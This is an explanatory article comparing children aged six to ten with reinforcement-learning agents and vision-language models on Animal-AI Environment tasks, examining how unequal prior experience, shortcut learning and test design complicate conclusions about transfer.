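# Children and AI agents on the same unfamiliar tasks: what the comparisons show about transfer from prior experience

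## What children and artificial agents bring to a new task

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2022) compared children aged six to ten with computer programs on the same unfamiliar levels of a video game. The game is set in a small fenced arena, where the player must reach a green sphere that stands for food. The children watched a two-minute video about the rules, played some tutorial rounds as often as they liked, and then used the arrow keys to steer through levels they had never seen. The programs' developers had not been shown the test levels, but they had a practice arena, called the "playground", that they could fill with the same kinds of wall, ramp and box.

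If a child does better than an AI agent on a new task, she may be good at reusing what she has learned elsewhere. She may also just have more to reuse, since she has spent six years reaching for things, walking round furniture and looking for lost toys, while the agent has encountered only a few kinds of object in one simulated arena. Both explanations predict the same score, so to choose between them, researchers need to control, or at least measure, what the child and the agent experienced beforehand.

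The comparison goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who suggested that engineers write a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it. Turing listed three things that shape an adult mind: its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. The initial state corresponds to innate endowment, which is whatever evolution gives a child, or designers build into a program, before any experience. Education and other experience together make up prior experience, which is everything a child has lived through, or a program has trained on, before the test begins.

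Turing assumed as a first approximation that a machine would need about as much teaching as a child. He expected the teaching itself to differ, since a machine without legs, for example, could not go out and fill the coal scuttle. Seventy years later, machines and children still differ, in ways that depend on the kind of program researchers test.

### Three kinds of artificial test-taker

Turing had experimented with a "child machine" that learned from rewards and punishments. A reward made the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment made them less likely. A reinforcement-learning agent works on the same principle. It is a program that learns which actions earn reward by trial and error, usually in a simulated world. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works in the arena game. At each step the agent receives a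 grid of pixels from a single camera, along with its own speed. It can push forward, push backward or do neither, and it can turn right, turn left or keep its heading, which makes nine possible actions. Food adds to its reward, and certain coloured zones on the floor subtract from it. Every step also subtracts a small amount, which discourages delay.

Training produces a policy, a function from observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. In current agents the policy is a neural network. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A common definition of the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. Training raises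 the expected return by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The agent gets no equivalent of the six-year-old's two-minute video, and no one tells it what a wall is or that food is worth having.

Turing argued that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, so a machine would also need an "unemotional" channel such as a language. Language models have such a channel, so an experimenter can give them a task in words. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and usually train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. The model has therefore been trained on many descriptions of people pushing boxes, but has little or no experience of pushing them itself.

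A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. One part of the network converts a picture into strings of numbers, and the rest processes them alongside the words. Developers train the whole network on large collections of images and text. Experimenters can show such a model a picture puzzle without first describing it. To play a game, both language models and vision-language models need a harness, which is software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. With a harness, experimenters can give the same test to every kind of test-taker. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) tested language models on forty of the arena levels that children and reinforcement-learning agents had already played.

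A child who reaches the last of forty levels has played the other thirty-nine and has probably learned something from them. Whether a program can also learn during the test depends on its design and the rules of the experiment. For reinforcement-learning agents, Kirk and colleagues survey the strict "zero-shot" setting, in which the agent faces new levels with no further training and no data from them, so its weights stay fixed. A policy that takes in the history of the current attempt can still adjust, for example by backing out of a dead end it has already tried, but that adjustment lasts only as long as the history does.

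Language models adapt mainly through their context, the text they are currently processing. If the context contains the rules of a new game and a record of past moves, the model's next move can depend on them without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, still described deployed language models as "largely static". Hernández-Lobato (2026) explains in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that a conventional model therefore processes the supplied material afresh with every request and discards it when the request ends. A harness can partly overcome this by saving notes and putting them back into the context.

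There are exceptions, and their number is growing. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) presents a method that updates part of a language model's weights while the model is in use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares changing the weights with changing the context. Context is easy to change and ready for the very next task, but it has limited room, which old and new experience must share, and a longer context requires more computation. Changes to the weights last without taking up that room, but they take a lot of computation to make, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another. Whether a model can learn during a test therefore depends on the particular system and the rules of the test.

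### Transfer, near and far

Transfer means using what was learned in one situation to do better in a different one. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with an imaginary five-year-old, Josie, who goes to nursery by car with her mother and walks to the shops with her father. From these and similar outings she forms the concept of a journey, which has a starting point, movement along a path, some obstacles and a destination. The concept leaves out details such as the car and its colour. When she has to fetch a magic ring from a distant castle in a new computer game, she therefore looks for a means of transport, perhaps a unicorn.

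Josie's concept is useful because it applies in places unlike those where she acquired it. Shanahan and Mitchell call the difference between the old and new settings the transfer gap, and measure transfer by it. Psychologists speak of near transfer when the new task closely resembles the old one, and of far transfer when the tasks look different and share little except an underlying structure. Near and far are matters of degree, and Beyret and colleagues offer a series of tests that runs from one to the other. An agent trains on many random versions of a two-by-two maze, then is tested on a three-by-three maze, a scrambled one with less regular walls, and finally a circular one.

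A novel task is one that the test-taker has not practised, though parts of it may be familiar. The child in the arena game has probably used arrow keys before and has certainly seen a ball. Kirk and colleagues take distinctions from research on language and apply them to stacking blocks. An agent that has learned to stack might face the same blocks in a new arrangement, a taller stack than any it has built, or blocks in a colour it has never seen. The agent has to ignore a change of colour, but for a new arrangement it has to recombine what it has learned.

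A task also becomes less novel with practice. Beyret and colleagues note that animal researchers are usually interested in how an animal behaves when it first encounters a type of maze, and treat earlier training on similar mazes as a confound, a rival explanation for success. Much machine learning research has instead given agents extensive practice on tasks that closely resemble the test. Mirtaheri and colleagues score an agent's first attempts at each task before it can learn anything from them. The agent learns from later attempts at the same task, but these don't affect its main score, which therefore reflects what it carried over from earlier tasks.

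### Why practice-like tests cannot expose a shortcut

In machine learning, the training distribution is the pool from which researchers draw training examples. Researchers usually test a network by holding back some of these examples at random, training it on the rest, and checking how it does on the ones held back. The network has never encountered those exact examples, so a good score shows that it has done more than memorise, but not what it has learned.

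Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show why with a toy problem. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore sorted the pictures correctly: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels. Held-back pictures from the same pool follow the same pattern, so no number of them can show which rule the network learned. When the stars are moved to where the moons used to be, the position rule gives a different answer from the other two. The network had learned position, and its performance on these pictures fell to chance.

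A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution and fails when conditions change. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) defines it by average error. The shortcut and the intended solution both perform well on the training distribution, but the shortcut's error is far larger on a different one. The paper lists cases from language processing and reinforcement learning as well as image recognition, so the problem extends to all the kinds of program described above.

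Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Students who learn a chapter by rote for a multiple-choice exam do something similar and get good marks for it. A child's success at a familiar kind of puzzle may also depend on a shortcut, so it deserves as much suspicion as a network's.

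The remedy is to test outside the training distribution, on cases that differ systematically from those used in training. Reinforcement-learning researchers were late to adopt this practice. Kirk and colleagues point out that many of the field's standard benchmarks tested an agent in the same environment where it had trained. Even testing on new levels may not be enough if the same generator produced the training levels, because both sets will share any quirks of the generator.

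It is harder to decide how different the new cases should be. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system trained only on faces. Asking it to sort cats from dogs would depart from its training but would be pointless. A fair test keeps the relation that the test-taker is supposed to have learned and changes the features that a shortcut could exploit. An experimenter can work out which features those are for a program with a known training set. Nobody has a full list of what a child has experienced, and a language model trained on a large share of the public internet has too much training data to check by eye.

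### What children know early, and the dispute over where it comes from

Many developmental psychologists now think that children are born with a good deal of knowledge, whereas Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The best-known version of this view is the theory of core knowledge. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, argues that infants have at least six core knowledge systems, covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The object system represents things as solid, moving along continuous paths and persisting when hidden. The agent system represents people and animals as causing events and acting efficiently towards goals. In Spelke's account, these systems work from birth, operate without awareness and have close counterparts in other animals.

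Infants cannot explain what they expect, so researchers rely heavily on where they look and for how long. Babies tend to look longer at an event when it changes in an informative way. If a baby stared when a ball seemed to pass through a solid shelf, a psychologist would take this as a sign that the baby had expected the ball to stop.

Researchers largely agree that children have some grasp of objects, space, number and agents early in life, but they disagree about how much of it is innate. *Is Empiricism Innate?* (2019) summarises the arguments. Nativists, who favour innate structure, point to abilities in very young infants and in people who had little chance to learn them. They add that the evidence available to a learner is often not enough to determine what humans end up knowing. Their opponents reply that powerful learning mechanisms could produce the same knowledge, sometimes soon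 after birth. For vision, much depends on the quality of what a newborn sees. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024) identifies a central nativist assumption, that a newborn's visual experience is too sparse and noisy to learn from without rich built-in structure. The nativist argument is weaker if early visual experience is richer than that.

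Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) raise a different objection in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* They accept much of Spelke's evidence but argue that calling core knowledge innate leaves its development unexplained. An ability that works at birth has had months to form in the womb, where the fetus is active and receives stimulation. Many of the relevant experiments also test infants who have already spent several months looking at objects. Their commentary is one of twenty-five that Spelke (2024) answers in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*. In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, Liu and Xu (2025) ask whether people will set these principles aside when the evidence contradicts them.

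The objection from Moore and Lewkowicz is much weaker against the claim that this knowledge appears early than against the claim that it is innate, and a comparison that starts at age six needs only the first claim. Whether a child is born understanding that hidden things still exist or learns it in her first months, she has understood it for years before she attempts the task. Designers can build comparable assumptions into a program. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would have prevented it from taking the position shortcut with the stars and moons. But Beyret and colleagues did not think a program could be relied on to start with an understanding of everyday physics, or even the ability to avoid an obstacle or push a box, so they supplied the playground for agents to acquire those abilities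 before the test.

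## Children and agents in the Animal-AI tests

Beyret and colleagues built the Animal-AI environment so that AI researchers could use the kind of experiment that comparative psychologists run on animals. Typically, an animal has to get food from an apparatus in a small enclosure. The experimenter makes sure that the animal meets the basic requirements, such as being able to walk and wanting food, but that these alone are not enough to get the food. The experimenter also removes any clue, such as a scent trail in a maze, that would let the animal succeed without the skill under study.

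The arena imitates this arrangement. It is a square forty units across, and the player controls a ball one unit across that cannot jump or hold anything. A green sphere adds points and ends the level. A yellow sphere adds points without ending the level, so a player who takes the green one too early may miss further points. Touching a red sphere or a red patch of floor costs points and ends the level, while an orange patch drains points for as long as the player stays on it. Walls can be opaque or transparent, ramps lead over or onto other objects, and the player can push boxes and U-shaped or L-shaped blocks. Designers can also black out the player's view by switching off the lights.

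The designers rebuilt many laboratory experiments with these parts. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes one called the cylinder test, in which an animal sees food inside a transparent tube. The openings face sideways, so the animal has to stop itself from heading straight for the food and go round to one end. Other experiments offer an animal two dishes and stop as soon as it has picked one. No experimenter can step in during a level of the game, so the designers put the player's ball on a raised platform. Once the ball has rolled off one side, it cannot climb back up to try the other.

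The full set has 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions, arranged in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. All the examples in this table come from the forty tasks that children later played.

| Level | What the player has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | Collect ten yellow spheres among ten red ones |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better reward, or wait for it | Leave a green sphere alone until two yellow ones have dropped |
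| 3. Static obstacles | Get round or over fixed objects | Go round a transparent wall to food visible behind it |
| 4. Avoidance | Get food without touching harmful zones | Zigzag between two red zones |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Work out where unseen food must be, or reach food that something is holding up | Search a maze with six arms |
| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier tasks with new colours or shapes | Cross an oddly coloured arena to food |
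| 7. Internal modelling | Repeat earlier tasks while the lights go on and off | Get round a red zone, partly in the dark |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food after it has gone out of sight | Retrieve two rewards that have rolled behind screens |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Judge which choice offers more | Choose between three rewards and six |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use a movable object to get food | Drag food out of a red zone with a hook-shaped block |

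Results on the mazes described earlier were an early sign that an agent might carry little from one task to another in this arena. Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on two-by-two mazes and another in arenas with randomly placed walls that did not resemble mazes. The maze-trained agent solved 99% of two-by-two mazes, 78% of three-by-three mazes, 55% of scrambled ones and 41% of circular ones. The other agent solved 64%, 70%, 53% and 39%. The maze-trained agent's lead therefore fell from 35 percentage points on the kind of maze it had practised to two on circular mazes. The researchers compared only one agent from each kind of training, the best it had produced, so a two-point gap means little, but the drop from 35 points is harder to attribute to chance.

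### The 2019 competition

The environment's first large trial was a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Crosby and Beyret wrote in their announcement that AI had made great progress on the hard problems and "it is now time to tackle the easy ones". Sixty teams spent four months training their agents in the playground without seeing the tests. Teams could submit agents to a private server, but they learned only how many tests each agent had passed.

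For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that did not learn. It added up the coloured pixels on the left and right of its view, then steered towards the colours of food and away from the colours of harmful things. Crosby and colleagues report that it passed 73% of the Y-mazes, where the player usually sees both rewards at once and has to pick the better one. It passed none of the object-permanence tasks. It also passed none of the detour tasks, because a detour begins with a move away from the food.

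Trained agents did better than the simple program, though not by much on tasks where steering by colour fails. The entries that beat the program overall passed an average of 18% of detour tasks, 8% of object-permanence tasks and 3% of tool-use tasks. No agent reached 10% on tool use. Entrants did best on Y-mazes, where the top team passed 61 out of 69, according to the Animal-AI Olympics results page.

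On tasks about support and gravity, in which food may fall or roll down from a height, the trained agents averaged 31%, against 41% for the program that only counted colours. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many ignored food in the top half of their view. Their explanation is that developers had trained these agents mainly with food on the ground, so the agents had never learned that food higher up was also worth having. If so, a gap in training, rather than a failure to reason about gravity, would account for much of the low score.

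Denys Makoviichuk developed the winning agent, "Trrrrr". He trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and gave its network a component that stores information from earlier moments. He designed training arenas by hand, trained the agent, watched it on his own test set, and then changed the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards to correct its failures. For example, he added a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent look for ramps. The agent's prior experience therefore depended partly on his repeated guesses about what the secret tests would require.

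While the competition was still running, Beyret and colleagues wrote that the best agents solved around 40% of the tests and that human performance was close to 100%. Voudouris and colleagues later pointed out that the human figure was an assumption for this game. Animals and children had solved many of the original experiments, but a computer version might be harder.

### Fifty-two children and thirty agents

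For *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, the researchers picked four tasks at random from each level and turned them into an online game. They recruited families through social media and paid each £5. They collected at least partial data on 107 children, of whom 59 finished all forty tasks. The researchers excluded seven of the 59 for not reaching a minimum standard on the first level, in some cases perhaps because the game had crashed. Of the remaining 52 children, 7 were aged six, 10 were seven, 16 were eight, 9 were nine and 10 were ten.

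The agents came from the competition. Of 61 entries, 54 had complete results for all forty tasks, and 30 of those met the same minimum standard. This rule removed 24 of 54 agents but only 7 of 59 children, so the children were compared with the stronger agents. Selection may also have favored the children, because 48 of them dropped out before the end and a child who was struggling had more reason to stop.

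The score for each task was the share of the available points that a player won. Players lose points from the first moment, so a perfect score of 1 is impossible, and a slow, careful solution earns less than a quick one. The researchers acknowledge that, with strict time limits, this score cannot distinguish a careful player who runs out of time from one who rushes around almost at random.

The children's median score was 0.63 and the agents' was 0.35. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first two levels, food retrieval and preferences, but the children did much better on each of the other eight. None of the thirty agents had an average score that reached the pass mark for static obstacles, generalisation, object permanence, numerosity or causal reasoning, while some children reached it on every one of those levels.

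Still, the children scored well below 100%, and their average score was below the average pass mark. Each task was solved by at least six children, however, so none of the tests was impossible for humans. The results also provide a measurement of human performance to replace what had been an optimistic guess.

Children's scores also fell steadily with each level, whereas the agents' scores dropped sharply at level 3, recovered, and dropped again at level 6. The designers' intended order of difficulty evidently matched the children's results better than the agents'. However, all the children played the levels in the same order, so tiredness could have added to their decline, and growing familiarity with the game could have masked some of it.

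Scores did not clearly improve with age, although a ten-year-old has had four more years of everyday experience with physics than a six-year-old. In the main analysis, each age group beat the agents, but no two age groups differed significantly from each other. With as few as seven children in a group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of age. An alternative analysis, which made stronger assumptions about how the scores were distributed, did find a difference between the nine-year-olds and both the six- and eight-year-olds.

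### What the agents could and could not do

Level 6 repeats earlier tasks with changes that shouldn't matter. In one task the player only has to cross the arena to some food, but the walls, floor and ceiling have unusual colours. As a group, the agents did much worse on this task than on the same task in ordinary colours. Trrrrr was an exception and did about as well as the average child. The group result is consistent with the agents having learned a shortcut during training, in which they relied on colours that had nothing to do with reaching food.

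Two other tasks use a Y-shaped obstacle made of fencing. The training playground had solid blocks but no obstacles of this shape. In one task the food is inside the Y and the player is outside, and in the other the positions are swapped. Voudouris and colleagues compared the agents' scores on each task with their scores on a similar obstacle from level 3. The scores differed significantly only when the player was inside the Y. The researchers suggest that the agents were using shortcuts that failed when the positions changed.

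The fence results are much weaker evidence than the colour results. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really none, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-values for the fences were 0.031 and 0.054. Only the first is significant by that convention, but the two results are almost the same, so they give little reason to think that swapping the positions made any difference.

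The researchers then looked closely at the two best agents, Trrrrr and "ironbar", which had come second in the competition and came first on these forty tasks. Their overall scores were almost identical, and each beat roughly a fifth of the children. On several tasks they also beat the average child:

- three of the four food-retrieval tasks
- two Y-mazes
- a zigzag path between red zones
- two of the tasks with the lights going on and off

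Quick reactions could explain the agents' simpler successes. The tasks with the lights off require the player to keep track of its position without seeing anything, so success there seems more impressive. But the agents received their speed and direction of movement as numbers, while the children had to read theirs from a display under time pressure.

Players with similar totals also had very different abilities. Two of the forty tasks required the player to hold back from an early reward to get a larger total, and the average child did poorly on both. Ironbar passed the one where the lights stayed on and failed the one where they went off, while Trrrrr did the reverse. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that neither agent had a general ability to wait, and that each succeeded because of some detail of the layout. Ironbar passed both level 3 tasks with ramps, but Trrrrr failed them despite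 its extra reward for moving upwards. In a later task, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp instead of looking for hidden food. When food was visible behind a transparent wall, both agents kept driving into the wall.

The average child failed all four causal tasks, as did both agents. Two of the tasks were versions of a classic experiment in which a person or animal pulls a string or hook to get food. Earlier research had found that human infants can solve a version of it at about 42 weeks, so ten-year-olds presumably can too. In the game, though, the hook is too large for the player to see all at once, and there is no way to pull it. The player must either turn away from the food to push the handle or reverse into it. If the controls can keep children from showing a skill they almost certainly have, they could do the same to an agent. The agents and the average child also failed the level 5 task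 of pushing a box to knock food off a post, although some children solved it.

### Unequal conditions

The children had several advantages over the agents on the day of testing. Besides the video and the tutorial rounds, they had twice as long for each task. The researchers chose that limit after a pilot in which five adults could not solve several tasks within the agents' time limit because they were still learning the controls. The children could also apply what they learned on one level to the next, which the agents could not do.

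Other conditions favoured the agents. They could act at every time step, with no delay from moving a finger, and they did not get bored. They had also trained for millions of steps in the test arena, while the children had a few tutorial rounds. Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences affected the results, and it is not clear that they cancel out.

The children played at home with no researcher watching, so a parent or older sibling may have helped, and a child could have played more than once under different email addresses. The teams had not told the researchers exactly how they built and trained their agents, so Voudouris and colleagues warn that other agents using deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with a large neural network) might not score as poorly.

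### Experience with games among the children

In the questionnaire, parents reported how often their child played video games and with what controls. The researchers also grouped players with similar patterns of scores across the forty tasks, and the children fell loosely into two clusters. Experience with joystick-controlled games predicted which cluster a child belonged to, with an association of 0.53 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). Age did not predict the cluster.

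A weaker association with keyboard games was not significant after correction for the number of associations tested. In their discussion, the researchers nevertheless attribute the differences in success to experience with keyboard-controlled games, although their analysis supports the link with joystick games instead. Because the children used a keyboard in the test, practice with the same keys would have been the obvious explanation for an advantage among keyboard players. Joystick players had to transfer something less specific, perhaps a habit of steering through a three-dimensional scene, but the study did not test this.

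Among the children, then, the pattern of results varied with a particular kind of prior experience but not with age. A child's score therefore probably depends on what she has played before as well as on how well she reasons about objects. If so, the gap between children and agents must also partly reflect experience, since children and agents differ far more in experience than the children do from one another. This evidence is suggestive at best. The clusters were weak, the researchers were exploring the data rather than testing a prediction, and children who often play such games may differ from other children in other ways.

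The two populations also overlapped. When the researchers clustered the children and agents together, ten children, including at least one of each age from six to ten, fell into the same group as 29 of the 30 agents. The remaining agent, ironbar, fell into the group with the other children. A second clustering method, less sensitive to unusual scores, grouped ironbar with the other agents and only four children.

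*Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which introduces a version of the arena for an agent with limbs, summarises the competition slightly differently. It reports that the best agents fell well behind children on everything except food retrieval, internal modelling (the tasks with the lights off) and numerosity. This summary covers only the best of the thirty entries, which would explain why internal modelling is among the exceptions. The similar results on numerosity are weak evidence of the agents' ability, because the children did badly too.

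### Agents trained since 2019

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) tried several later agents on the same tests in a journal paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, which first appeared as a preprint in December 2023. One was Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of how its world behaves and had achieved leading results in the video game *Minecraft*. Another used a standard version of PPO, the algorithm behind both of the best 2019 agents.

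The organisers had hidden the tests from the competition's entrants but had published them by 2020, so the researchers could train the new agents, Dreamer-v3 and PPO, directly on them. Training started with one version of each food-retrieval task, and the researchers added one level at a time until it included one version of all 300 tasks. They then tested the agents on all three versions of each task, so the agents had already trained on a third of the test arenas, and the rest differed only slightly.

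Dreamer-v3 and PPO still did badly. Among 64 competitors, including the original entries, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th and PPO 61st, one place behind a program that moved at random. A program with hand-written rules for finding food and no training would have come 27th. Trrrrr and ironbar, whose developers had never seen the tests, remained well ahead.

The paper expresses the differences as odds, the chance of passing a task divided by the chance of failing it. Compared with random movement, the children had about 47 times the odds of passing, Trrrrr and ironbar about 22 times, and Dreamer-v3 between six and seven times. PPO was not distinguishable from chance. If random movement passed one task for every twenty it failed, 47 times those odds would be more than two passes for every failure. The paper's analysis uses a single multiplier for each kind of player across all ten levels, so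 it doesn't show that the top two agents beat the children on food retrieval. It includes all 59 children who finished the game in the 2022 study, and they played only forty of the tasks.

The new agents' lower scores do not show that reinforcement learning had got worse, because the agents differed in several ways. Trrrrr had trained for 70 million steps and the new agents for 25 million, but ironbar had trained for only 20 million, so the amount of practice cannot be the whole explanation. The 2019 developers had also designed their training arenas by hand and adapted the algorithm to the game, and the new agents saw a coarser picture, of 64 by 64 pixels instead of 84 by 84. Beyret and colleagues had warned from the start that when both the algorithm and the training arenas vary, nobody can credit a score to either one alone.

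A smaller experiment in the 2025 paper compared agents that used the same algorithm but were trained differently. The agents had to press a button and then collect the food it released. Some trained on the full task from the beginning. Others started right in front of the button, where they were likely to hit it by accident, and then started progressively further away. All trained for two million steps. Dreamer-v3 learned the task either way, but did significantly better with the gradual approach. PPO learned to press the button only with the gradual approach, and even then solved only a few arrangements.

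Four tasks per level are too few to establish that a player has a particular ability, as the opposite results of Trrrrr and ironbar on the waiting tasks suggest. A later set of tests in the same arena has more than 13,000 variations on object permanence. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, used three families of these tests to check a method for inferring abilities from scores. They applied it to thirty artificial players with known strengths and weaknesses. Some understood that hidden objects still exist but had another serious weakness, such as poor navigation. Others, called "fraudsters", behaved as if they understood this but did not. The two groups are easily confused if they are judged only by their pass rates.

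### Language models in the arena

In 2024, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* tested three language models that could also take in images on the children's forty tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. None had special training for the game. Instead, a written prompt described the arena, the kinds of object in it and how to move, warned about transparent walls and gave advice on judging distances.

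The harness gave the models three commands. "Go" moved the ball a chosen distance, "Turn" rotated it by a chosen angle, and "Think" let the model write down its observations and plans. After each short script of commands, the model received a new picture and its remaining health, a running measure of its points. It could see its earlier pictures and scripts from the same task, but nothing from previous tasks. Each model tried every task three times.

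The models completed some of the tasks on the first two levels and very few after that, with scattered successes on levels 5, 6 and 8. None of them did better than the ten best agents from 2019 on any level, and the children were ahead on every level. On the hardest levels, the models and agents both scored too close to zero to tell which were better.

The children had watched a two-minute video showing the objects and controls, so in a second experiment the researchers gave the models a similar introduction. They added a worked example to the prompt, with pictures of a tutorial level and a sequence of commands that solved it. They tried this only on the first three levels, where the models had already had some success. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude got slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2. Each model made only twelve attempts per level,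 so one extra success raises its score by about eight percentage points, and we would expect mixed results like these if the example had little effect.

The researchers conclude that the models may lack physical common sense that children have, but their description of the games suggests another explanation for at least some of the failures. A child sees the scene change continuously and can correct her course at any moment. The models received only one picture at the end of each script, so a model that turned right round could miss food that had been in view halfway through the turn. Models also often made steering errors after they had located the food: they lined up almost perfectly, rolled just past it and had to turn round to try again.

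The models could also use only thirty scripts per task, which especially hurt them when they had many rewards to collect or many small adjustments to make. The children and the 2019 agents had no such limit. All three models date from the first half of 2024, so the results describe that generation using that particular harness. Attempting all forty tasks in one continuous context would have let the models learn from one level to the next, as the children could, but the researchers could not afford to try it.

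## Why unequal experience makes the result hard to read

Shanahan and Mitchell acknowledged in 2022 that the children brought years of everyday life and inborn abilities shaped by evolution to the arena game, while the agents had experienced only a sparse virtual world. They still thought the comparison worth studying because some children had solved tasks that looked very different from anything they had encountered before. They concluded that the agents lacked abstraction, the ability to recognize an underlying similarity between two situations, form a concept from it, and apply that concept to a new situation.

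Shanahan and Mitchell overstated the children's success when they wrote that the children "were able to solve all the tasks", which is true only of the children as a group. Voudouris and colleagues report that at least six of the 52 children solved each of the forty tasks, but different children may have solved different tasks, and the study does not report that any one child solved them all. The average child failed several tasks, including the one that Shanahan and Mitchell chose as their main example.

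### A reward on a pillar

In that task, a green sphere rests on a pillar, too high to reach, and the player has to knock it off by pushing a tall box into the pillar. According to Shanahan and Mitchell, 42% of the children solved it, including 60% of the ten-year-olds, and none of the agents did. If these percentages refer to the 52 children in the main analysis, six of the ten ten-year-olds and 16 of the 42 younger children (38%) succeeded. With two fewer successes, the ten-year-olds would have done about as well as the younger children, so this is weak evidence of improvement with age. The difference between 22 of 52 children and none of 30 agents is very unlikely to be due to chance.

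It is hard to say how wide a transfer gap those 22 children crossed. By Shanahan and Mitchell's definition, the gap is wide if a concept applies in many more, and more varied, situations than the ones it was learned in. This definition has no unit of measurement. It also makes the gap depend on the learner's history, so the same task can involve gaps of different widths for different children.

The introduction to the game had not prepared the children for this task, since neither the video nor the tutorial levels included an object on a pillar. But the children had already played the sixteen tasks on levels 1 to 4, which Shanahan and Mitchell do not mention. Those tasks at least gave them practice in steering the ball and showed them what happens when it hits things.

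Ordinary life had probably taught the children more than video games had. Any six-year-old has wanted something out of reach, and has used one object to poke or push another. Some may have done nearly the same thing as in the game, such as using a stick to free a ball stuck high in a tree, an example Shanahan and Mitchell give. A child who has done that only needs to recognise the same problem on a screen, while a child who hasn't must combine things learned separately. The parents' questionnaire asked about video games but not about experiences like this, so nobody knows whether the children who solved the task had already solved a similar problem.

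The agents' histories are just as unclear. Voudouris and colleagues did not have the training curricula, so they could not tell whether any developer had put food on a pillar during training. Many agents ignored food in the top half of their view, and an agent that did this would fail the pillar task before the box became relevant.

### How a concept carries over

Shanahan and Mitchell describe how an imaginary agent might solve the pillar task on its first attempt. They call this account a speculative "just-so" story, because in 2022 nobody knew how to build such an agent.

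The agent begins with a general concept of getting hold of something, formed from many earlier attempts. The concept includes an actor, a target, a movement towards the target, and a final state in which the actor has the target. The agent treats itself as the actor and the green sphere as the target. But the resulting plan is incomplete, because the sphere will not drop when the agent reaches the pillar.

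To fill the hole, the agent also needs the concept of moving one object by pushing another into it, here using the box as the tool. It must then add the step of bringing the box to the pillar and combine everything into a single plan. Any young child is familiar with both concepts, and the hard part is retrieving them and fitting them together.

One psychological account of the matching step is structure mapping, which Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. It holds that people make analogies by matching whole systems of relations rather than isolated features. Shanahan and Mitchell apply the theory to an agent that remembers pushing a rock into a fence to shake food off it. They represent the memory and the new scene as separate graphs, with nodes for objects, attributes and actions, and lines between the nodes for relations such as "rests on".

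| Role | Remembered event | Pillar task |
|---|---|---|
| Thing wanted | Food | Green sphere |
| Support | Fence | Pillar |
| Movable object | Rock | Tall box |
| Action | Push the rock into the fence | Push the box into the pillar (inferred) |
| Result | The food drops | The sphere drops (inferred) |

The first three rows match things the agent can see. The agent then copies the missing action and result from the memory, a step Shanahan and Mitchell call completion. The match does not have to be exact. The sphere's colour may correspond to nothing in the memory, and part of the skill is knowing that this doesn't matter. A learner forms a general concept by finding one intermediate graph that fits many remembered events.

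If this account is right, an agent could fail because it has no memory of things falling off their supports, or because it cannot match such a memory to the new scene. It could also fail earlier, at dividing the scene into objects. Structure mapping starts from a scene already divided this way, but the competition agents received a grid of pixels. Shanahan and Mitchell consider this starting point a weakness of the theory, because the best way to divide a scene depends on which memory the learner is comparing it with.

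They conclude that, whatever a child had done before, success required "a formidable capacity" to map old experience onto a new scene. That seems right for the children who solved the task. But the agents' failure does not show that they lacked this capacity, because even an agent that had it would fail without relevant experience to map.

### Equal scores from unequal histories

Suppose three learners, Ana, Ben and Cleo, take the same new test, and each hour of relevant experience adds a fixed number of points to a learner's score. The numbers in this example are invented.

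| Learner | Score without relevant experience | Hours of relevant experience | Points gained per hour | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 50 |
| Ben | 20 | 100 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Cleo | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |

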